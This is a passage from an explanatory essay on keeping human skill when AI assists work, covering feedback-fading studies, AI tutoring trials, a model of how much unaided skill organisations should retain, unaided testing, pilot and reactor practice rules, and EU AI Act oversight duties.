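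Someone also has to decide when to fade the assistance, and learners do not reliably fade it themselves. In *Self-Control of Haptic Assistance for Motor Learning* (Williams, Tseung and Carnahan, 2017), people traced a curve with their weaker hand, using a stylus on a small robotic arm that could pull them back towards the line. Fifteen of them could choose before each of twelve practice blocks whether to have this help. They chose it for an average of 2.0 of the first six blocks and 2.4 of the last six, so as a group they did not fade it. One person never chose it, and another chose it eleven times. But Williams and colleagues also cite studies in which learners on a ski simulator or a balance platform gradually gave up the poles they could use for support.

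A firm that wants to fade the AI's help therefore needs a way to measure each person's skill and someone to act on the results. If it fades the help during real work, it also has to accept that people will miss some errors.

### Speak up only about large errors

Bandwidth feedback appears only when a learner's error exceeds a threshold. It automatically becomes less frequent as the learner improves, because fewer errors are large enough to trigger it.

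Sadowski, Mastalerz and Niznikowski (2013), in *Benefits of Bandwidth Feedback in Learning a Complex Gymnastic Skill*, tested bandwidth feedback on a far harder movement than pushing a slide. Thirty competitive acrobats, all boys aged about 11, spent sixteen weeks learning a round-off into a tucked backward somersault, making 640 attempts each. Half were told about every error they made, and the other half only about errors in key elements of the movement, such as body position at take-off and landing, which 26 coaches had helped to identify. The first group received about 7.9 corrections per session and the second about 5.5.

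Judges scored the boys one day and one week after training, in tests without feedback. The boys who had heard only about key errors scored higher than the others, by 6% of the ten-point scale on the first test and 7% on the second. They also improved between the tests, while the others hardly did. Sadowski and colleagues give effect sizes of 3.18 and 3.65, which would put the average boy in the key-errors group above more than 99.9% of the other group.

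Effects that large are suspect. They may be partly due to how similar the boys were. All had scored between 9.0 and 9.2 on basic routines, and when scores vary so little, a difference of 0.6 points can amount to several standard deviations. The researchers also compared the boys' joint angles with those of elite acrobats. The significant effects on that measure were between about 0.8 and 1.0, which is still large but more believable.

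The experiment changed what feedback the boys heard as well as how much. Perhaps they learned more because their coaches had stopped commenting on minor points. That would suggest designing an AI reviewer to leave out comments on style, but it would not show that people need practice without feedback.

Few studies have tested thresholds with an AI. The AI tutor for brain surgery used the same threshold for every group that heard it. The spreadsheet tutor that waited before correcting errors differed from the tutor it was compared with more in timing than in the size of error it allowed.

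Silence is harder to interpret in checking. The acrobats took silence to mean that an attempt was correct, and with a coach watching, that was nearly true. When an AI doesn't comment on a function, the code may be fine, a fault may be below the threshold for comment, or the AI may have missed one. A reviewer who treats all silence as approval will miss the errors that the AI doesn't flag, which are the ones she is there to catch.

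### Let the user choose

Many people prefer to choose when they get help. For years, movement researchers thought that people also learned more by choosing than by having the same schedule set for them.

A 2022 meta-analysis by McKay et al. pooled 52 results from 2,061 people and found a moderate average benefit before correction (g = .44). The benefit appeared only in published experiments, not in unpublished ones. Correcting for publication bias reduced the estimate to g = .107, with a plausible range of .047 to .18. Other corrections give a range that includes zero, so there may be no benefit.

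*Self-Controlled Feedback and Behavioral Outcomes in Motor Skill Learning* (2025) is much more favourable. It combines 29 studies and estimates the benefit at 0.63 on retention tests and 0.68 on transfer tests. It reports signs of publication bias in both results but does not correct for it. Instead, it shows that the average hardly changes when any single study is left out, which rules out a single outlier as the cause but can't reveal the effect of unpublished studies. The corrected estimate is therefore more credible.

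A large new experiment supports the meta-analysis. In *Exercising choice over feedback schedules during practice is not advantageous*, St. Germain, McKay and colleagues (2022) had 228 people swing a lever to a target angle in 225 milliseconds without seeing their arm. Choosing when to get feedback improved their later accuracy by only g = .05, with a plausible range from −.12 to .23. It also didn't help them estimate their own errors, which was supposed to be why choosing works. The large benefit in the grip-force study, which had groups of 17, now looks like an exception. McKay worked on both the meta-analysis and the new experiment, but the experiment's data are new.

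These studies mostly do not address the choices that AI users make. In the lever experiment, participants who chose their own feedback schedule had to take feedback on exactly 24 of 72 attempts, so they decided when to get it but not how much. AI users also decide how much help to get, and whether to ask for a comment or the whole answer. In the fraction experiment by Liu and colleagues, most people who could choose freely mainly took answers.

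*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) looked for a way to leave people that choice but improve how they used it. In the study, 704 UK adults practised ten fraction problems and then solved six more alone. Most had an AI assistant that explained how to approach a problem and gave the complete answer only if they explicitly asked. After each problem, some also read a short message about how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their own practice, and what to watch for next. Others earned fewer points for a correct answer if they had asked for more help.

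People who got the messages asked for complete answers less often. They solved about 66% of the final problems, compared with 60% for people who had the assistant without the messages. The points penalty reduced people's overall use of the assistant but had no reliable effect on requests for complete answers or on performance on the final test. A cash penalty might have worked better.

The benefit of the messages is uncertain. Maier and colleagues used a one-sided test, as they had planned, but under the usual two-sided test, chance alone would produce a difference in final scores at least that large about 6% of the time. The final test also came in the same session, so it could not show whether any benefit lasted. The group that got only the messages solved 67%, hardly more than the 65% solved by people who never had an AI, so at best the messages prevented a loss.

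Letting people choose freely takes no setup, and adding short messages takes little. But the people who most need practice may choose it least. In the same experiment, people with less confidence in their ability to do the task alone asked for more answers and scored lower.

### Give hints instead of answers

Hints have the best evidence from trials with AI. The idea is that someone who gets a hint still has to produce the answer, unlike someone whose arm is guided.

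*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared two forms of AI help in high-school mathematics. Nearly a thousand students practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints but withheld answers, or without AI. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that the chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor by 127%. When the students later worked without AI, those who had used the chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without it. The tutor largely avoided this harm.

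This is strong evidence that the form of help matters, because the researchers decided which form each student got. It is weaker evidence that hints were the reason, because a tutor that merely held back answers would be unlikely to raise practice scores more than a chatbot that gave them. The two must have differed in other ways too. A 127% gain in practice was followed by no clear gain on the exam, about as large a gap between performance and learning as any reported with AI.

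Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, say that this is still the only adequately powered trial to compare such forms of help on later unaided work. They also cite a small study in which people using a chatbot that only asked questions did worse on an immediate test than people using one that gave answers, because most of the first group lost interest. By contrast, users of *HelpCoach* (2026), which steers people towards asking for specific help, improved their knowledge scores by 1.9 points, compared with 0.3 for users of an ordinary assistant.

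Loss of interest was also a problem in the longest trial. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed students in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. In randomly chosen grades, students in daily remedial mathematics sessions used the practice website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which coaches students without giving answers. The other grades had their usual remedial lessons, which often included practice software without conversational AI.

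The students with Khanmigo gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more per school year, about what researchers would expect from Khan Academy without AI. Nearly all the students tried the tutor, but the typical student wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Chalkbeat, an education news outlet, reports that many students wrote about other things or tried to get the tutor to give them the answer.

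Sal Khan, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, prefers another figure from the trial, a gain of 0.14 for students who took part actively for a full year. Khan founded the organisation that makes the tutor, but had no part in the trial. The figure is a fair estimate of the whole programme's effect on students who stay in it, but it does not show that coaching caused the gain, because the programme also gave students about 30 more minutes of practice a week on the site.

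The trial found neither harm nor much benefit from the coaching. A tutor that withholds answers can't teach students who don't talk to it. Supervision by human tutors may help. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial with 165 students in which human tutors checked each message that an AI tutor drafted. Students did at least as well as with human tutors alone, but the trial did not compare hints with answers.

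Hints take longer than answers, and people can get around them. *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026) notes repeated findings that students who exploit a tutoring program's help, for instance by asking for hints until the answer appears, learn less. Weaker students may do this more often, so exploiting the help may not be the only cause. At work, it is also odd to give a reviewer a hint when the AI has already found the fault and the deadline is that day.

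### Keep some work free of AI

The simplest rule is to do some of the work with the AI off, since people lose skills they don't use. The movement experiments add little support for this rule, because removing feedback on some attempts helped only slightly at best.

Among endoscopists who alternated between work with and without AI, unaided detection fell in Poland but not in Japan. Neither study assigned people to different amounts of unaided work, so nobody knows how much would be enough to protect the skill, or whether the Polish doctors would have done worse with less unaided work.

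Working without the AI teaches a person little if she never finds out what she missed. The lawyer could read a contract unaided every Friday for a year and repeat the same mistake each time. She needs a colleague or the AI to check the contract afterwards and show her what she missed. If the AI does this before anyone signs, the client loses only time.

### When withholding help is unacceptable

Practising without AI sometimes puts other people at risk. Suppose an endoscopist finds an adenoma in 28 of every 100 patients without AI, and the AI would raise this by a fifth, to about 34. If she does 100 colonoscopies with the AI off to maintain her skill, about six patients will go home with an adenoma that she would have found with it on. A hospital would struggle to justify this to those six, particularly as nobody has shown that the practice protects later patients.

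Delaying the AI's help can protect the skill while still giving the patient the benefit of the AI. A radiologist can read a scan and record her opinion before seeing the AI's marks, and the patient waits only a few minutes longer. This is harder in a colonoscopy, because the doctor would have to examine the bowel a second time with the AI on.

Practice on past cases avoids the problem. The hospital could save recordings of colonoscopies, remove the AI's marks, and ask its endoscopists to point out every adenoma before they see what the laboratory found. No patient is at risk, and the doctors get reliable feedback within minutes. The hospital can also include many cases that the AI got wrong, which a doctor might otherwise see only a few times a year.

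But watching a recording doesn't give a doctor practice in handling the camera, though simulators can provide some. A doctor who knows that every recording may contain something to find will also look harder than she would at the end of a long list of patients. A hospital can reasonably rely on practice with past cases, but whether it preserves skill with live patients hasn't been tested.

The same reasoning applies outside medicine. To give a programmer practice, a firm should not switch off an AI that might catch a security flaw in a payment system, but it can switch the AI off for work on an internal tool that thorough automatic tests will check anyway.

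### How the schedules compare

In the table, "tested with AI" means a trial compared the schedule with another form of AI help. "Analogy" means the evidence comes from movement experiments or other kinds of study.

| Schedule | Grade | What the evidence supports | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt first | Tested with AI | Fewer people follow wrong advice; effect on later skill unknown | Most of the time the AI would save |
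| State judgement and confidence | Analogy | Mixed results from guessing one's own errors | A few seconds per case |
| Delay or batch | Analogy for skill | Good results with simple movements, conflicting ones in mental tasks; a 30-second wait reduced reliance on wrong AI advice | Errors can spread while people wait |
| Fade | Analogy | Two small movement experiments | Someone must measure skill |
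| Threshold | Analogy | One striking gymnastics study that also changed the content of feedback | Small errors pass, and silence is ambiguous |
| User chooses freely | Doubtful | Little or no benefit from choosing | People who need practice may avoid it |
| User chooses, with messages about own use | Tested with AI | Fewer requests for answers and slightly better unaided scores, in one trial | Small |
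| Hints instead of answers | Tested with AI | Largely avoids the harm that answers do; no clear gain over having no AI | Slower, and many people lose interest |
| Regular work with AI off | Analogy | Unused skills fade; the right amount is unknown | Slower, with more missed errors |

### An illustrative week for a code reviewer

The following illustrative schedule is untested, and its figures are invented. A reviewer checks 40 changes to a company's software each week, and an AI system comments on every one. Each review takes her 20 minutes if she sees the AI's comments from the start, or 35 minutes if she first reviews the change alone and then compares her findings with the AI's.

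| Day | Reviews alone first | AI comments visible from the start | Other practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday to Wednesday | 2 changes a day; she writes down each fault and her confidence, then opens the AI's comments | 6 changes a day | None |
| Thursday | 2 changes; she finishes both before she opens any comments | 6 changes | None |
| Friday | None | 8 changes | 2 past changes with known faults, AI off (60 minutes); a look back at what she and the AI missed (20 minutes) |

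The week's work takes 1,000 minutes instead of 800, so the practice adds 3 hours and 20 minutes. The AI still comments on every live change before anyone approves it, so the practice does not let extra faults through. Urgent repairs are exempt.

Software picks the eight changes at random, since she might otherwise pick the easy ones. If she misses a fault that the AI found, the AI first tells her which part of the code it is in and lets her look again. An automatic formatter handles spacing and layout so that she doesn't see trivial comments about them. At least one of Friday's past changes contains a fault that the AI missed when the change was new, because those are the faults the company most needs her to find.

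A beginner might start by reviewing four changes alone each week, and raise that number by one every two weeks. If an experienced reviewer who checks eight alone each week started to miss more errors, the company could raise her number to twelve, which would take another hour a week.

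## How much unaided skill should an organisation keep, and how can it be tested?

Practising without the AI takes time now and helps only if the AI later fails or misses something. How much practice is worthwhile depends on how good the AI is, how fast skill fades, and what else could catch an error. In September 2026, Gan and Gan published a mathematical model of this choice. In the model, an organisation that gets a better AI keeps less human skill, even though its managers know what they are giving up.

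### Why a better checker makes skill worth less

In the model, an organisation's staff look for a particular kind of error with help from an automated checker. Sometimes they have to work without it, perhaps because the service is down or the work has changed in a way the checker can't handle.

Gan and Gan measure skill with d′, the index of how well people tell faulty cases from sound ones. When sources of evidence are independent, the squares of their d′ values add up:

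d′² = baseline + skill + checker

The baseline is what people could do without special training, and skill is what training and practice add. The checker's term is zero when the checker is off. In the model's numerical example, the baseline is 0.25, so staff with a skill of 2.46 have a d′² of 2.71 without the checker. If they wrongly flag 5% of sound cases, they catch 50% of the errors. A checker that adds 6.25 raises d′² to 8.96, and they then catch 91% of the errors at the same rate of wrong flags.

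Suppose training gives these staff one more unit of skill. Without a checker, they catch 61% of errors instead of 50%. With the checker worth 6.25 units, they catch 93% instead of 91%. With a checker worth 16 units, their rate rises only from 99.6% to 99.7%.

Skill is also expensive to keep. In the example, 15% of it disappears each period unless the organisation replaces it, either by paying for training or by having staff do some routine work by hand, which is slower than automating it. The organisation bears all the harm from missed errors itself, so it has no reason to be careless. It chooses whatever minimises that harm plus the cost of keeping skill.

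The table shows what happens with three different checkers. Each row starts after a long stretch in which the checker worked.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Skill | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | After 5 periods without it | After 10 periods without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
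| Best | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, the organisation stops routine practice entirely. Its staff catch almost every error until the checker fails. They then catch 21.5%, not much more than the 12.6% that people without special training would catch. They recover because the organisation starts rebuilding their skill at once.

All these figures are simulated. Gan and Gan chose the costs, the rate of skill loss and the frequency of failures to illustrate the argument, and a "period" has no set length. They prove the direction of the effect only under the model's assumptions, and its size in a real organisation could be very different.

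The best checker is still worth having, because over a long run that includes failures, the organisation that uses it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest checker. During failures, however, the organisation with the best checker misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the one with the weakest. Every missed error is equally harmful in the model, so an organisation that could survive errors spread over time but not many at once should keep more skill than the model's recommended level.

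### Reasons to keep too little

Real organisations often bear only part of the harm from their errors, and customers or patients bear the rest. If the organisation with the middle checker bore 30% of the harm, it would keep a skill of 0.57 instead of 2.46, and its staff would catch 23% of errors instead of 50% when the checker first failed. If it bore less than about 3%, it would not invest in skill at all.

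Managers may also leave before the losses appear. Catrinescu summarises a 2026 model by Caosun and Aral in which a manager decides how much a worker uses AI and can rationally give up long-run skill for short-run output. Catrinescu extends it to a firm with junior and senior staff, whose manager looks three years ahead. In the main scenario, the firm loses no output until 2032, when it begins to run short of senior staff. The loss reaches 1.5% by 2035 and 9% by 2050. The savings are immediate, so a manager deciding in 2026 would see only the savings. These dates come from a simulation too, and the losses would be smaller if people also gained tacit judgement by reviewing an AI's work.

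One remedy is a minimum standard. Gan and Gan consider a rule that staff must always be able to catch at least 50% of errors without the checker. They calculate its effect on the combined cost of keeping skill and missing errors. The rule adds nothing to this cost with the two weaker checkers, because the organisation would keep that much skill anyway. With the best checker, it raises the cost by about 15%, from 0.701 to 0.807 per period. That is still well below the 1.203 with the middle checker, so in this example the organisation could meet the standard and still benefit from adopting the best checker, leaving aside the checker's price.

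A standard also spares the organisation from having to estimate how often the checker will fail. Few organisations have seen enough failures to know.

### Retraining comes too late for the first errors

An organisation might plan to retrain its staff if the checker ever fails. The plan does nothing for the decisions they make before the training takes effect. Suppose the staff need a skill of 1 to meet the organisation's standard and lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training first helps four periods after the failure begins. They have to get through the present decision and the next three on the skill they already have. If they start at exactly 1, they fall to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.729. To have 1 left at the fourth decision, they must start with

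1 / 0.9³ ≈ 1.372

or 37% more than the standard seems to require. If training took eight periods to help, they would need more than twice the standard.

If the standard is to catch 50% of errors, the same arithmetic implies that staff who start at the standard would catch only about 41% by the fourth decision. They would have to start at about 60% to still catch 50% at that point. Both estimates assume the baseline and the 5% false-alarm rate from the simulation.

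The reserve can be smaller if trainees are about to qualify, if working by hand during the failure maintains the skill, or if the checker soon comes back. The simulated organisations in the table recover quickly partly because their training helps in the next period. They would take longer to recover if training took four periods to help.

Knowing only that a checker works, say, 80% of the time doesn't help an organisation much in deciding how much unaided skill to keep, because the length of failures also matters. In the model, if failures come at random, one period at a time, the benefit of a first unit of skill is 2.46 whether or not the checker is working. If the same amount of downtime comes in long stretches, the benefit is 1.98 while the checker works and 4.38 once it has failed. Long failures therefore give the organisation less reason to keep skill in advance and more reason to rebuild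 it once the checker has failed.

### When the model's assumptions fail

The model describes how people lose skill through disuse. In it, staff keep their skill through training and unaided work, and gain none from work they do with the checker on. It leaves out the possibility, raised by the movement experiments, that people who practise with constant help learn less from that practice. The senior patent lawyers got better at unaided review after three months with an AI, and if that is common, the model exaggerates the loss of skill. Gan and Gan accept that some forms of assistance may preserve or improve skill.

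A better checker can also make human skill more valuable, for example when only an expert can interpret its output. This can happen even in the model if the organisation tolerates false alarms on fewer than about 2.3% of sound cases and catches fewer than half of the errors. Extra evidence from either the checker or the person then makes further evidence more useful.

The model also assumes that people and the checker make independent mistakes. If both rely on the same faulty reference document, they will miss the same errors, and adding their d′² values will overstate how much they catch together.

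In the model, a good checker helps with every error of the kind in question, but real AI systems can have blind spots. When Litvak planted errors in psychology papers, every AI system tested missed the same seven omissions. Staff have to catch errors like these without help even when the AI is working perfectly, so their chance of doing so is closer to the 21.5% in the table than to the 99.3%. An organisation that plans only for outages will therefore undervalue the skill of its staff.

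Finally, the model assumes that staff know when the checker has failed. If they don't notice, they may go on trusting it. The model also assumes that errors are no more common during a failure than at other times, but a software change that stops the checker from working may also introduce bugs. An organisation that assumed a constant error rate would then hold too small a reserve.

### What can stand in for human skill

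Gan and Gan do not argue that people should do as much of the checking as possible. An organisation may need little or no human skill in reserve if it can postpone the decision, suspend the service or bring in outside experts in time, or if it has a second checker that keeps working when the first one fails, which is doubtful if both depend on the same supplier.

Staff can also catch more errors if they are allowed to raise more false alarms. If the organisation with the best checker lets them wrongly flag and hold up 20% of sound cases instead of 5%, they catch 50.6% of errors when the checker first fails, up from 21.5%. A software company could tolerate the extra delays for a few days, but a hospital would find it harder to defend sending four times as many healthy patients for biopsies.

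To decide how much skill to keep, an organisation therefore has to specify which errors its staff must catch, what share of them, and how many false alarms it can accept. The skill they need is

skill = [z(share caught) − z(false-alarm rate)]² − baseline − remaining checkers

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, as before. To catch 90% of errors with 5% false alarms and no other checker, staff need (1.282 + 1.645)² − 0.25, or about 8.31. That is more than three times what the organisation with the middle checker keeps. With 20% false alarms they need 4.26. If help would take time to arrive, the organisation then has to add the reserve for skill lost while it waits.

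### Testing people with the AI off

The formula is useful only if an organisation can measure its staff's skill. Gan and Gan propose planting known errors in cases that experts have verified, and mixing these with sound cases. Staff who haven't seen the cases then look for the errors with the AI switched off. The organisation records both the errors they find and their false alarms. It repeats the test with new cases over time and records how much practice and training each person has had.

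The organisation should also test the staff with the AI on, and the AI by itself. Suppose the staff alone have a d′² of 2.71 and the AI alone has 6.25. If their evidence is independent and the staff use the AI's evidence fully, they should reach 8.96 together. If they reach only 6.25, the staff are adding nothing to the AI. They may be deferring to it, or both may be detecting the same things. Some shortfall is normal if the AI gives only a pass or a fail, because that gives the staff less information than a graded score would. If the AI's own score falls between tests, the work may have changed in ways it can't handle, and the organisation can find this out before anyone reports a failure.

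A test that uses planted errors shows only whether people catch the kinds of error its designers thought to include. It may also overstate how well people do in ordinary work, since they may try harder when they know they are being tested.

The number of cases is a bigger practical problem. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25. A reviewer who catches 50% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate could easily score as though she caught between a third and two thirds. Such a test can show whether she is far below a 90% standard. In the simulation, one period's loss of skill lowers d′² by 0.37, which the test can't detect because the standard error of d′² is about 0.8. By the same formula, each of two tests would need roughly 7,500 faulty and 7,500 sound cases to detect a loss that small four times in five.

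Waiting longer between tests helps because the loss grows. After five periods without practice or training, the loss would be about 1.4, and a few hundred cases of each kind would be enough. Adding sound cases also helps, because most of the uncertainty comes from them when the false-alarm rate is low. With 400 sound cases instead of 100, the standard error of d′ falls to 0.16.

The code reviewer in the illustrative schedule looks at two past changes every Friday, so she would need about two years to review even 200 cases. A team of 20 reviewers on the same schedule would need five weeks. Most organisations can therefore use the test to find out whether a team is losing skill long before they can tell which members are.

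Repeated tests would reveal a decline in skill but not its cause, and the Polish colonoscopy study had the same problem. Gan and Gan therefore propose a trial, not yet run, in which teams receive a checking tool in random order. All the teams would take regular tests with the tool off, and those still waiting for it would serve as the comparison. The researchers would also assign extra training at random to see whether it can replace the lost practice.

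### Practice rules for reactor operators and pilots

Some regulators already require people to stay in practice. The US federal regulation *Licenses* (eCFR) requires nuclear power plant operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who works fewer must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work before returning. Operators also take an operating test and rehearse a loss of coolant every year, and they rehearse the malfunction of an automatic control system every two years. They may use a simulator for both rehearsals.

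The shift rule measures time in the job, so an operator could meet it by working seven quiet shifts while the automation did nearly everything. The rehearsals and the annual test are closer to what Gan and Gan have in mind, because they show how operators respond to particular failures.

eCFR's *Pilot qualification* requires US airline pilots to have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft, or in a simulator, within the past 90 days. Pilots who miss this requirement must make three more with a check pilot supervising, including a take-off with a simulated engine failure. This rule doesn't require pilots to turn the automation off, although the World Economic Forum article presents them as a model for other professions because they "must regularly fly without autopilot".

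In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, encouraged them to have pilots fly manually more often. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, found that the FAA had no way to determine how often pilots flew manually. FAA officials estimated that automation was in use 90% of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported this. Of nine randomly selected airlines, only two had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions.

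Proficiency tests did not reliably measure manual flying skill, because pilots could use automation during many of them. One examiner told the auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to avoid mistakes in front of a grader. Asking pilots how often they flew by hand would not have helped much either. The audit cites a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80% of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Their average scores on manual manoeuvres were below the FAA's standard.

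The FAA replied that it had already tightened its training rules. Airlines had until 2019 to start training and testing pilots on flying departures and arrivals by hand. The auditors answered that the FAA had not explained how it knew this would be enough.

The audit also covered monitoring, the part of a pilot's job that most resembles checking an AI. Only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans the auditors reviewed specifically mentioned monitoring. The auditors asked the FAA to develop ways of measuring how well pilots monitor. The FAA agreed to define pilots' monitoring duties but rejected metrics as a basis for training.

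The audit is ten years old and the FAA may know more now, but the audit still shows that a regulator can encourage practice for years without finding out whether anyone practises. For people who check automated work, Gan and Gan suggest borrowing three requirements from the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and a supervised return for anyone who falls short. They would base the minimum on the share of errors people need to catch, not on hours worked.

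### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems but sets no minimum amount of practice. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the main duty of the companies that develop these systems is to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it malfunctions and, in the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, "remain aware" of automation bias.

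The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority".

Neither article specifies how much competence is necessary, how to test it, or how to maintain it once the AI does the routine work. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the duty concerning automation bias will be hard to enforce, and that by concentrating on developers the Act does too little about bias that comes from a system's design or the setting in which people use it. The World Economic Forum article goes further than the Act. It recommends that overseers demonstrate that they can override the AI, and that employers schedule regular work without it.

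A separate duty, in Article 4, concerns what staff know about AI. The EU weakened it in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Organisations must take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Even a high level of AI literacy would not replace knowledge of the work itself. The lawyer could understand exactly how her AI system works and still not see that two clauses together let the supplier leave without paying.

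The same regulation postponed Articles 14 and 26, which would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026, so neither duty is in force as of December 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to AI in sensitive uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU said it postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

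Many systems will be exempt from these duties for longer. If a system is already on the market before the relevant date, the duties will apply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private hospital could keep using an AI system first sold in 2027, with the same design, and never have to show under Article 26 that its doctors are competent to oversee it.
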